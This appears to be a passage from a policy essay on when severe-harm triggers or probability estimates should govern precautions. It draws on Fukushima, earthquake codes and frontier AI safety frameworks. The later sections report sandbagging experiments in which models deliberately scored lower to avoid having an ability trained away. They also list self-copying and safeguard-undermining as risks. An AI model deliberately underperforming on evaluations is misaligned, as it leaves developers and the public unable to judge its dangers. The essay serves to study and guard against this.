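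Dominitz and Manski suggest softening this by giving each possible state a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to one. Dominitz and Manski also allow a weight for a residual state, which stands for everything nobody thought of. Suppose releasing a model without an extra safeguard looks better in every known state, and adding the safeguard would cause a regret of at most $1 billion in those states. In the residual state, leaving it out could cause a regret of up to $500 billion. A weight of 0.01 reduces that figure to $5 billion, which is still more than $1 billion, so adding the safeguard is the better choice. If the weight is only 0.001, the figure falls to $0.5 billion and leaving the safeguard out is better.

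This is a useful way to express why an option with unfamiliar dangers deserves more caution than one with familiar dangers. It makes the problem of the unknown probability more visible but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose between 0.01 and 0.001, and Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find this difficult.

### The conditions for precaution

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited use of maximin in a 2006 paper on the precautionary principle. Sunstein quotes his example, in which you can choose either a gamble between receiving $100 and being shot, or a gamble between receiving $50 and getting a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second gamble is the better choice, because an extra $50 doesn't justify the risk of being shot.

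Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and must find some possible outcomes of the other options hardly acceptable. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that a decision-maker can ignore disasters that are merely imaginable.

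Under Gardiner's conditions, the same worst case can justify a filter on an AI model without justifying a ban, because the gains given up must be small. A filter that blocks detailed questions about making pathogens takes almost nothing away from most users. If vetted researchers can still use an unfiltered version, most of the scientific benefit remains too. Withholding the whole model would deprive every user of all its benefits, including any medical ones.

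Sunstein discusses four objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown. One is that maximin is trivial, because nobody needs a theory to justify avoiding a possible catastrophe at almost no cost. Real disputes are about expensive precautions, and eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and income. This is a good objection to broad bans, but a weaker one to cheap safeguards, which companies don't always adopt even when the argument for them is trivial.

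Another objection is that maximin implies infinite risk aversion, because it would sacrifice any gain to improve the worst case slightly. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when probabilities are unknown, because it depends on knowing that the bad outcome is unlikely. Some economists reply that people always have probabilities, because their choices reveal them. Sunstein answers that we could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this wouldn't mean the dogs have good evidence about the dangers.

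The objection he takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range, such as above 1% and below 5%, which lets them do better than maximin. Catastrophic misuse of AI doesn't fit neatly into either of his categories, because experts give numbers, so the uncertainty isn't pure, but some of their ranges have no firm lower bound.

Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much one would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it, which seems absurd because the possible loss is so small. Sunstein's test also supports strong precautions if the worst case is mass death and the safeguard costs little. His two questions correspond to L and C in the break-even formula, so his advice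 amounts to a rough break-even analysis for people who can't put a number on p.

Others draw stronger conclusions for AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" from Sunstein's earlier work would justify regulating existential risk from AI even without conclusive evidence. A Lawfare article argues for maximin where a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophic harm. Applying that word, like Gardiner's "realistic", requires a rough judgement of probability. Without such a word, a rule would have to treat all disasters of the same size alike, however far-fetched.

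### Can a large enough loss justify any cost?

As the loss L grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero, so an unlimited loss would justify any safeguard against any possible catastrophe. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change in 2009 and called it the dismal theorem.

His argument needs two assumptions. The first is about how much people value extra consumption when they are poor. In a standard model, the value of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−η), where c is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra dollar becomes worth 10,000 times as much when a person's consumption falls to 1% of its present level, and 100 million times as much when it falls to 0.01%.

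The second is that the probability of such collapses falls slowly. Scientists have only limited data for estimating how uncertain future growth is, so extreme outcomes get more probability than they would under a normal distribution. If a collapse to 0.01% is 100 times less likely than a collapse to 1%, it adds 100 times as much to the expected value of a dollar. In Weitzman's model, the sum grows without limit as worse collapses are included, so society should be willing to give up almost anything now to secure a little more consumption in the future.

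William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail of the distribution is very fat and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that a society would pay an unlimited amount to avoid an infinitesimal chance of having nothing, and people don't behave this way. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the expected loss is finite.

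Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity but leaves a practical problem. Suppose a harm ten times larger is only five times less likely. Each tenfold step in size then adds twice as much to expected loss as the step before, so the total depends mostly on where the analyst stops. Two analysts who agree about every probability up to $1 trillion will get very different totals if one stops there and the other stops at $100 trillion. Weitzman mainly concluded that cost-benefit results for catastrophes are less reliable than they look.

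Even human extinction has a finite value in some of the methods governments use. LaTourrette and Willis valued a life at $3 million or $6 million, figures typically used by two US agencies. At $6 million each, eight billion lives are worth $48 quadrillion. A $1 billion safeguard that removes 80% of an extinction risk would then be worth its cost if the risk were above about one in 38 million a year. This calculation leaves out future generations, which many philosophers think matter most, so the true break-even probability may be much lower. Still, it shows that very severe harm can justify a large but limited amount of spending.

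A remaining objection is that people can imagine any number of catastrophes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about extinction through alien invasion. Spending $1 billion a year on each of 1,000 imaginable disasters would cost a government $1 trillion a year. Some precautions would also conflict. Delaying a model because it might help someone make a pathogen could delay a vaccine against a different pathogen.

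A consequence trigger therefore needs some test of credibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses much the same criteria as OpenAI. A model must open a credible path to severe harm that existing tools don't, though the harm may be unlikely. This excludes an alien invasion, which no AI model makes more likely, but includes a novice making a known pathogen with a model's help, because researchers can name the steps and test the model on many of them. The nuclear regulators' cutoff for faults that had moved in the past 35,000 years works in a similar way, but it is harder to judge whether a path is credible than to date a fault's movement.

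### The dispute over thresholds for AI

One reason Koessler and colleagues give for basing capability thresholds partly on risk thresholds is consistency. A company that chooses its capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may accept much more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. Expressing the risk limit for both areas in the same units, such as expected deaths per year, would make the difference visible. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

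To set a capability threshold from a risk limit, a company would work backwards from the limit. Suppose it allows a 0.1% chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and expects five serious attempts a year. Each attempt can then have at most about a 0.02% chance of success. The company would put the threshold at the level of ability where a model might push the chance above this. If there are really 50 attempts a year, the risk at the threshold is about ten times the limit. Few readers would notice this error, because the threshold describes only what the model can do and doesn't show the estimated number of attempts behind it.

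Because estimates can be this inaccurate, Koessler and colleagues want companies to treat them as one consideration among several. They also warn that ignoring likelihood can make capability thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Copying a limit from another industry would also be difficult, because the limits they cite for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

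The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between limits on training computation and limits on risk. The Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds can miss how people use a system after release. Since its members are the companies that use these thresholds, its approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. But the judgement is fair, because testing whether a model can find software flaws is much easier than predicting the damage criminals would do with them.

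A capability threshold doesn't prevent what the Forum's later report calls "risk creep". Some companies judge whether a deployment is acceptable by considering only the risk their model adds to what is already available. If 20 models in a row each add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they add one percentage point, even though no single release looks serious. Measuring risk against a fixed baseline would prevent this, but it would also restrict a careful company whose rivals had dropped their safeguards.

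Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, want numbers for the total risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which gives their own views and not those of the institute as a whole, they reviewed frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and objected that companies listed dangers they could foresee and treated the rest as negligible. They want each developer to estimate the chance that it overlooks a dangerous ability, that its tests miss one, and that its safeguards fail. They would also like a figure for dangers nobody has anticipated, even if it is a guess.

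The best argument for rough risk estimates is that the difference between a 20%, 2% and 0.2% chance of disaster matters in practice, so a guess to the nearest factor of ten is worth having. The payoff table supports this when the possible loss is $50 trillion. The stronger safeguard is worth its $1 billion cost at every estimate in that range, so the developer can choose it over the weaker one without knowing which estimate is right. But withholding the model, which costs $150 billion, is better than releasing it with the stronger safeguard only if the probability is above about 1.5%. The developer should therefore withhold the model at 20% or 2%, and release it with the stronger safeguard at 0.2%.

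The demand is hard to satisfy because expert surveys produced answers that differed by factors of 200 or more. A company that guessed 0.2% could not show that a critic who guessed 20% was wrong. Collman and colleagues think publishing estimates would at least let others examine the disagreement. They also expect an honest estimate to show that developers should stop, and if they are right, that would explain why companies have been slow to publish one.

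### How companies could game each rule

Companies can game a risk threshold by changing the estimate. If a risk model multiplies six uncertain inputs, lowering each by 30% reduces the result by 88%, though no single change would look unreasonable by itself. A company can also divide one risk into several and apply the full limit to each. US rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulator replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. A company that applied the combined limit to each hazard separately would have tripled the allowed risk.

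One proposal is to have different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the total. Outsiders should take part, and regulators may need to make their own estimates. Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that national nuclear regulators define the acceptable risk and operators have to prove that their plants meet it. Operators therefore can't set a convenient limit, but they can still choose convenient assumptions in their proof.

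A capability threshold gives a company fewer numbers to adjust than a risk estimate does, but the company can still run a weak test. The model will appear less capable than it is if the company gives it too little time, leaves out useful tools or stops before finding the best way to prompt it. A model may also deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Geologists don't have this problem when they dig a trench across a fault to study it. Collman and colleagues worry that sandbagging would make tests least reliable for the most capable models.

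A company could also avoid the trigger by changing its definition, for example from "meaningful help" to "decisive help", or by raising the number of deaths that counts as severe. Even a definition written in good faith can hide how much risk it allows, as California's scenario cap did until USGS calculated the chance of collapse. But anyone can compare a new definition with the previous version, while outsiders may have no way to detect a change in a private estimate of how many people will attempt an attack.

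Capability tests are easier to police than risk estimates, provided that outsiders get enough access to repeat them. If a company says its model can't take over a well-protected computer and an evaluator finds that it can, the evaluator has strong evidence against the company's claim. The evaluator would have only a competing opinion if they disagreed about whether to expect five attacks a year or 50. Risk estimates become harder to manipulate as more of their inputs come from measurements that other people can check.

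### Which decisions suit each rule

A consequence trigger is likely to decide better under these conditions:

- The safeguard costs so little compared with the possible harm that its break-even probability is below the lowest credible estimate.
- Tests show that the safeguard works against the harm in question.
- Only a few models or installations could cause the harm, so the rule doesn't impose its cost everywhere.
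- The harm would be irreversible, so nobody could use the first disaster to improve the estimate.

A risk estimate is likely to decide better under these:

- The precaution is expensive or would give up large benefits.
- The estimates rest on evidence that outsiders can check, and most of them fall on the same side of the break-even probability.
- The worst harms are so rare that moderate ones cause most of the expected loss.
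- Many hazards compete for the same money.

Decisions about frontier models often meet conditions from both lists, because a developer may need to add cheap filters to a model and also decide whether to release it at all. Under a mixed rule, the developer would handle these decisions separately. It would state a lowest credible probability for each kind of catastrophe and require every safeguard worth its cost at that probability. For more expensive steps, such as a long delay, it would publish its range of estimates and the break-even probability, so critics could see which assumption determined the decision.

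For the $50 trillion catastrophe, a developer that used 0.01% as its lowest credible probability would have to add any safeguard that removed 80% of the risk for less than $4 billion a year. At 0.001%, it would have to add such a safeguard only if it cost less than $400 million a year. The developer would have an interest in choosing the lower figure, so a regulator or an outside panel should set the probability.

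## When the event was larger than the design assumed

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. Nearly three years earlier the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had received a calculation of a tsunami high enough to flood the same buildings. TEPCO asked specialists to examine the assumptions behind the calculation, and they had not finished when the tsunami struck.

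### The design heights at Fukushima

TEPCO built Units 1 to 4 on ground 10 m above sea level, with the seawater pumps at 4 m. Its first design assumed a tsunami of 3.122 m. Nuclear Engineering International traces that height to the 1960 earthquake in Chile, whose waves crossed the Pacific. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* gives the heights the company adopted later. It mentions the 2008 calculation but not the result, so the figures for 2008 and 2011 come from court records.

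| Year | Tsunami height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Waves from the 1960 Chilean earthquake |
| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Government assessment of offshore earthquakes; TEPCO did not adopt this height |
| 2009 | 5.4–6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data |
| 2011 | About 15.5 m | Deepest flooding around the main buildings |

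Under the civil engineers' method, an analyst picked the past tsunami that had affected the site most, modelled the earthquake that caused it, and varied the model within reasonable limits to find the highest wave. The method used scenarios, without recurrence rates. The society put no earthquake source on the deep trench off Fukushima because nobody knew of a tsunami that had started there.

Five months later a government committee of seismologists concluded instead that a "tsunami earthquake" could happen anywhere along the trench. In this kind of earthquake, the fault slips so slowly that people on land feel little shaking, although the wave is large. The committee estimated the probability at about 20% in 30 years for the whole zone, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022). It had counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and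 1896. That is a rate of 0.0075 a year, or 20% over 30 years by the return-period formula. For any one 200 km stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, the committee's estimate was about 6% in 30 years, or roughly one earthquake every 500 years.

The evidence for this was thin. None of the three earthquakes had originated off Fukushima, and seismologists disputed whether two of them were tsunami earthquakes at all. The committee's parent body later graded its confidence in both the location and the rate as C, on a scale from A to D. According to a Tokyo High Court judgment of June 2025, published by the Courts of Japan, the Cabinet Office had wanted to hold the assessment back. Its disaster planners doubted that an estimate with so little geological support could justify heavy spending. They settled for a warning in the preface about the limits of the data.

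### How the dispute over probability delayed action

In August 2002 the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that such an earthquake would cause at the plant. A TEPCO engineer argued against it for about 40 minutes, and the regulator agreed to let the company first find out how the committee had reached its view. TEPCO consulted a committee member who had objected to parts of the assessment. It then told the regulator that it would address the matter through research on tsunami probabilities, and the regulator accepted this.

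Researchers turned the dispute into weights on a logic tree. In 2004 six seismologists weighted the view that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. Two gave it 100%, two 50% and two 30%, for an average of 60%. A study for TEPCO the same year weighted both sides equally and put the chance of a 10 m tsunami at Unit 4 at just under one in 100,000 per year. TEPCO ordered another study in 2009, which put the chance at just under one in 10,000. TEPCO received the results at the end of March 2011, weeks after the accident.

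Meanwhile, TEPCO's engineers had decided they couldn't leave out the government's earthquake. The regulator had ordered every plant to recheck its safety against new guidance from 2006, and one of the likely reviewers had given the government's view full weight in the survey. In January 2008 the engineers had an affiliate use the civil engineers' method to model the 1896 earthquake as if it had happened off Fukushima. The model produced a wave of 15.707 m at the southern end of the site, which would flood the ground near Unit 4's reactor about 2.6 m deep.

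On 10 June 2008 they showed this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. To keep the water out, TEPCO would need a wall about 10 m high on top of the 10 m ground, or a lower wall and an offshore breakwater. They also told him that the government committee had given no clear evidence for its view, but that nobody could rule it out scientifically. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question first, which TEPCO expected to take about three years.

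The academics and other utilities that TEPCO consulted accepted the plan. At Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant farther south, some staff asked whether it was right to put the problem off. The company went along with TEPCO for the official review, but it did part of the work without waiting for seismologists to agree. By September 2009 it had raised an embankment and fitted flood doors. The embankment was too low for the worst wave the company had calculated, and the High Court considered the doors inadequate as waterproofing.

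Muto had reasons to ask for a study, because the evidence was weak and the wall would have been a large project. But TEPCO could have commissioned the study and protected its emergency power in the meantime. The probability of the wave mattered much more for the decision about the wall than for the one about the doors.

### What arrived in 2011

The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and ruptured an area about 450 km long and 200 km wide. The government committee had expected a magnitude of 8.2 on the tsunami magnitude scale, and the real event measured 9.1. If that scale is read like ordinary earthquake magnitude, the event released about 20 times the expected energy. Water up to 5.5 m deep surrounded the main buildings and flooded the emergency generators and switchgear on their ground floors and in their basements.

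TEPCO had calculated a tsunami that could cause the accident, but the one that arrived was larger. Their heights were similar, 15.7 m in the calculation and 15.5 m in the event, but the calculated wave reached 15.7 m only at the southern end of the site. On the east side, directly in front of the reactors, it stayed below the 10 m ground level. The real tsunami came over the east side as well and flooded almost the entire site.

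The Onagawa plant, farther north, was closer to the earthquake but had no meltdown. Its owner, Tohoku Electric Power, had built it on ground about 14.8 m above sea level. The earthquake lowered the coast there by about 1 m and the tsunami reached about 13 m, leaving a margin of less than a metre. Some water still got into the basement of one reactor building, but one of the plant's outside power lines kept working and all three reactors shut down safely.

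Tohoku Electric's planners chose higher ground for Onagawa with older disasters in mind, including a tsunami in 869, even though the company's first estimate of the largest tsunami was only about 3 m, much like TEPCO's. TEPCO cut a bluff more than 30 m high down to 10 m, which made it easier to land heavy equipment and pump seawater. In 2008 Tohoku Electric also doubted that it had to accept the government's view of the trench. When a TEPCO executive asked at a meeting in February 2009 how Onagawa was dealing with tsunamis, an engineer replied that the plant had stood on high ground from the start.

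### Whether the disaster was foreseeable

Japanese judges have disagreed about who, if anyone, should have acted on the calculation. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three to one that the state did not owe residents compensation for failing to order TEPCO to protect the site. The majority reasoned that TEPCO would have responded to such an order by building a seawall designed for the calculated tsunami. That wall would have been strongest in the southeast, they reasoned, and the actual tsunami was so much larger that it would probably have flooded the site anyway. The majority therefore did not need to decide whether the regulator should have foreseen the danger.

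Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the regulator could have recognised the danger by about July 2003. A wall would have taken years to build, and the reactors would have been running unprotected until it was finished, so he thought waterproof doors and openings were also necessary. Builders could have finished them well before 2011. The buildings' outer walls withstood the real tsunami, and most of the water came in through doors and other openings, so he concluded that waterproofing would probably have prevented the accident. In a concurring opinion, Justice Hiroyuki Kanno replied that before the accident no expert seems to have seriously argued for more than a seawall.

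A month after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen (about $97 billion) in a suit by 48 shareholders, Fortune (2022) reported. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court found that the government assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability". The court held that nuclear operators must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote. The defendants argued that the risks were unpredictable and the studies were not credible, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

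The award provides a rough loss figure for the break-even formula. If a 10 m tsunami would cost TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, a fully effective precaution was worth up to about 133 million yen a year at the probability in the 2004 study and up to about 1.3 billion at the probability in the later study. Flood doors might be worth their cost at either figure, while a large seawall might be worth it only at the higher one or at neither.

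Both rulings in 2025 favoured the executives. In March the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the acquittal of two of them of professional negligence. The court accepted the lower courts' finding that the assessment didn't show a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 m, because the assessment lacked positive evidence, had a low confidence grade and had not been fully adopted by other public bodies. In June the Tokyo High Court cancelled the 13.32 trillion yen award.

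The High Court reasoned that if the executives should have foreseen the tsunami, they would have had to shut the plant down, because they could not have left the reactors running for the years it would take to build a wall. The two Fukushima plants produced about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area, and fuel for replacement power cost more than ten times as much per unit. The judges therefore concluded that the executives would have needed evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected, and that a disputed assessment was not enough.

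*News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, objects to using electricity supply and prices to excuse inaction. The High Court was right that a more expensive precaution needs stronger evidence, which also follows from the break-even formula. But it judged the cheaper precautions by the cost of the most expensive one. The shareholders had argued that builders could waterproof the buildings in about two years. The judges answered that the wave might have come during those two years, and that engineers of the time would not have relied on waterproofing alone. Those points may justify not making individuals pay trillions of yen, but they are a poor reason not to start work, because watertight doors that take two years to fit reduce the risk in every year after that.

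Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. The High Court's answer may change, since it didn't expect science ever to predict tsunamis like the one at Fukushima precisely and therefore urged a stricter standard for future cases.

Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought TEPCO had neglected a simpler duty, which was to report the 2008 calculation to the government promptly. It reported the calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until they met the technical standards, so he reasoned that if the regulator had ordered protection soon after a prompt report, the reactors might all have been shut down when the tsunami came. This duty has the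 advantage that TEPCO could have reported the calculation without believing it.

### Two places missing from the list

On 31 October 2002 a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck the Molise region of southern Italy. In the town of San Giuliano di Puglia a school collapsed, killing 27 children and a teacher. Italy had not classed the town as seismic, so the law did not require builders there to design for earthquakes. In 1998 seismologists had proposed adding the town to the seismic zones, but the government had not acted. A storey that builders had added to the school also contributed to the collapse.

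In 2003 Italy redrew its earthquake zones and put every municipality into one of four, including those that had no zone before. Regions could still decide whether to require earthquake design in the lowest zone.

The February 2011 Christchurch earthquake came from a fault hidden beneath the hills on the city's southern edge, which was missing from New Zealand's hazard model. The earthquake had a magnitude of only 6.2, but it was shallow and close to the city centre, and it killed 185 people. The model included a background rate for earthquakes away from known faults, so the code already required buildings in the city to withstand some shaking, though much weaker than what occurred. Three months after the earthquake, the government raised the code's hazard factor for Christchurch by 36%, from 0.22 to 0.30.

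### What a consequence trigger would have changed

Three different errors led to these disasters. TEPCO discounted a severe scenario it had already calculated. The seismologists behind the scenario set the maximum earthquake magnitude too low. In Italy and New Zealand, the dangerous place or fault was missing from the list the rules relied on.

A consequence trigger is meant to stop a company from discounting a severe scenario. Under one, TEPCO would have had to protect its emergency power once a credible body had described an earthquake that could flood it, whether that earthquake came every 500 years or every 50,000. But TEPCO could still have disputed whether the body was credible, because it doubted that such earthquakes could happen off Fukushima at all, as well as how often they happened. A workable trigger therefore has to name the body whose judgement counts. If a published government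 assessment had been enough, even one with a confidence grade of C, the rule would have applied to Fukushima from 2002.

The trigger would not have corrected the assumed size of the earthquake. If the Supreme Court majority is right, TEPCO could have complied fully by building a seawall for the government's scenario and still lost the plant. A probability estimate has the same weakness if its models leave out larger earthquakes, although a logic tree can include a branch in which they occur.

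A missing source is also a problem for both methods. It is often worse for the trigger, which has nothing like the background earthquake rate that gave Christchurch some protection.

Engineers can rely less on listing possible causes by working backwards from the failure. A reactor that loses all cooling will melt down, whatever cut off the power. In 2012 the US nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool if any extreme natural event disabled their normal power. The high ground at Onagawa similarly protected the plant against tsunamis up to a certain height, whichever fault produced them. Such protection still depends on the severity of the harm, but engineers don't have to foresee the cause.

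### Severe AI scenarios that await more study

OpenAI's 2025 framework lists several risks that remain under study and have no capability thresholds, so a test result in one of these areas does not by itself require stronger safeguards. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, models that copy themselves and survive without human help, models that undermine safeguards, and models that deliberately do badly in tests. This resembles TEPCO's referral to the civil engineers. As at Fukushima, a severe possibility can remain under study for years without anyone having to decide what protection is needed in the meantime. The parallel is inexact because OpenAI listed these risks for not yet meeting its criteria for a threshold, and not specifically because it lacked a probability. Its general monitoring may also catch some of these behaviours.

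OpenAI took the opposite approach with Astra, treating it as possibly Critical before it was sure. There is no public example of an AI company calculating that a specific catastrophe could happen and then shelving the result. The lack of examples is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because the public learned of TEPCO's 15.7 m tsunami estimate only months after the Fukushima accident.

Kusano's duty to report would help here, since a company can report a result while it still disputes the probability. California's SB 53 moves toward such a duty by requiring large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally to the state, normally every three months. The state can see some findings before a disaster, but only those the company has chosen to treat as assessments of catastrophic risk.

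### Tests that understate what a model can do

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, just as the largest earthquake on record gives a lower bound on what a fault can produce. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Testers who try it 20 times have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of never seeing it succeed, while a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. Even a perfect score, such as Astra's 100% on OpenAI's first hacking test, does not show how much harder a task the model could manage.

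Developers can reduce these ordinary limits of testing with more attempts, better tools and harder tasks. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails, is a different problem. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave several models a multiplication test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the answers right when an accompanying document gave it a reason to score high, but 34% when the document warned that developers would train the ability out of any model scoring above 50%. The score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 82% to 62%.

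Apollo's document stated the reason to fail, which a real test would not do. But a model that suspects it is being tested for dangerous abilities might work out the reason for itself. Recognising a test could then make a model look less capable as well as better behaved, and either would lead the developer to underestimate the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives hidden abilities as one reason AI developers may need to act earlier than other high-risk industries did.

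Capability thresholds share this error with risk estimates because both use the same test results. Requiring a developer to strengthen safeguards when it can't rule out an ability helps only if the developer has reason to doubt the tests, and a model that fails them convincingly gives it none. A developer can check by briefly training a copy of the model on the task. If the copy's score rises far more than so little training could explain, the model probably had the ability already.

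### Harms that a framework leaves out

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks cover different harms. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with earlier ones. Anthropic added sabotage by its own models as a category and removed radiological and nuclear risks. It also removed references to cyber operations, which had been under "active assessment" but were never a formal category. The policy doesn't explain the removals. Williams and Freund speculate that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

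Less than six months later, OpenAI rated a model Critical, the strictest level in its framework, for the first time. The rating was for cybersecurity, a harm for which the other company's framework had no threshold.

Anthropic's policy is reserved for worse harms than OpenAI's, so a cyberattack that cost $300 billion could count as severe for OpenAI and still fall outside Anthropic's policy. A category's absence from Anthropic's policy therefore doesn't show that the company misjudged the danger, and it doesn't mean the company lacks safeguards against it. Anthropic restricts the cyber abilities of its public models, and its separate compliance framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's law, covers cyberattacks as well as radiological and nuclear threats.

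The omission still matters because Anthropic's policy doesn't ask for a strong argument that models are safe from misuse in cyberattacks, as it does for the harms on its list. Critics therefore have less basis for objecting if the company's cyber safeguards weaken. Without a stated reason, outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic considered cyber catastrophes too unlikely, not severe enough, or better handled elsewhere. If it considered them too unlikely, then a framework that otherwise relies mainly on severity also depends on an unpublished probability.

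Harms that nobody has thought of yet are harder to address. Most of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI assessment scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Williams and Freund expect that frameworks will need to keep changing, and Anthropic's addition of sabotage shows that a company can extend its list before a disaster. But San Giuliano was on a proposed list for four years before the school collapsed, so somebody also has to be responsible for adopting the additions.

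AI companies could follow Italy in leaving nothing unclassified. A framework could set a minimum level of safeguards for every highly capable model, including secure storage, monitoring and a tested way to stop it, even if the model had not crossed a threshold for any listed harm. These measures would be less effective than safeguards designed for a particular threat, but they would give some protection against threats no one had listed.

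## When required protection was missing or did not work

Italy put every town in a seismic zone, but this protects people only if builders follow the zone's rules and the rules produce buildings as strong as engineers expect. Earthquakes have exposed failures of both kinds. They have also forced hospitals to send patients away from buildings that were still standing.

### Hospitals that stood but could not stay open

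The main building of Olive View Hospital, on the northern edge of Los Angeles, was almost new when the San Fernando earthquake struck in February 1971. Its ground-floor columns shattered, leaving the upper storeys leaning, and three of its four stair towers toppled. The ground floor of a separate psychiatric building collapsed. Three people died at the hospital, and the area lost the use of it when people injured in the earthquake needed treatment.

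California responded with the Hospital Seismic Safety Act of 1973. New hospitals had to be able to keep working after an earthquake, and the state took charge of checking their plans and construction. Los Angeles County rebuilt Olive View on the same site with stiff steel and concrete walls. In January 1994 the Northridge earthquake shook the new hospital at more than 0.8 g at its base and 2.3 g at its roof. The frame was almost undamaged, but sprinkler and chilled-water pipes broke, water poured through the building, and staff had to evacuate the patients.

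At 2.3 g, equipment on a roof must resist a sideways force of more than twice its weight. Stiff walls stop a building from bending far, which protects windows and partitions, but they can pass strong accelerations to pipes and machines. A stronger frame is therefore not enough to keep a hospital open. According to Structure magazine, US codes cover ceilings, sprinklers and ventilation, but engineers and inspectors often give these less attention than the frame.

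The targets for ordinary buildings are even lower. An office should be usable straight after an earthquake of the size that comes about every 50 years. In a 500-year earthquake, people should be able to get out safely, and in a 2,500-year earthquake the building shouldn't collapse. A hospital should be usable straight after the 500-year earthquake. To limit damage to a hospital's contents, codes typically allow each storey to lean by no more than 1% of its height, compared with 2% for an office. For a storey 4 m high, that is 4 cm instead of 8 cm.

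The return-period formula gives an office about a 10% chance of experiencing 500-year shaking within 50 years, roughly ten times its intended risk of collapse. That shaking could make many offices in the same city unusable at once, though not all of them. The seismologist Lucy Jones has said that California is "creating disposable buildings", and that making them 50% stronger would add only about 1% to construction costs. Structure magazine replies that stronger new buildings wouldn't make the many weak old ones any safer. It adds that a city can't function without water, power and telephones, which building codes don't cover. In 2018 California's legislature passed a bill to set up a group to consider a standard for getting buildings back into use, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it.

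After the Northridge earthquake, California extended its earthquake standards for hospitals to older buildings and set deadlines for meeting them. Owners first had until 2008 to strengthen buildings likely to collapse or stop treating inpatients in them, and lawmakers extended that deadline several times. By 2030 hospitals must be able to keep operating after an earthquake, with enough water and fuel on site for 72 hours. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2019 that meeting the 2030 standard would cost between $34 billion and $143 billion. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have given hospitals in general more time, but signed another that allowed some small, rural and financially weak hospitals to ask for up to three more years. More than half of the state's hospitals still had at least one building that did not meet the 2030 standard.

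AI developers face a similar gap between avoiding disaster and staying in service. Stopping a dangerous model can prevent harm, but everyone who relies on the model loses it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply lessons from aircraft and other critical systems to AI. They describe four states a system can be in: working normally, in error, safely stopped, or failed with losses. They want AI developers to plan for recovery as well as for normal operation. A developer could, for example, keep an older, well-tested model ready to take over. Without a backup, staff who see a worrying alert must weigh a possible catastrophe against a certain interruption for millions of customers, and may wait too long.

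### Steel frames that cracked

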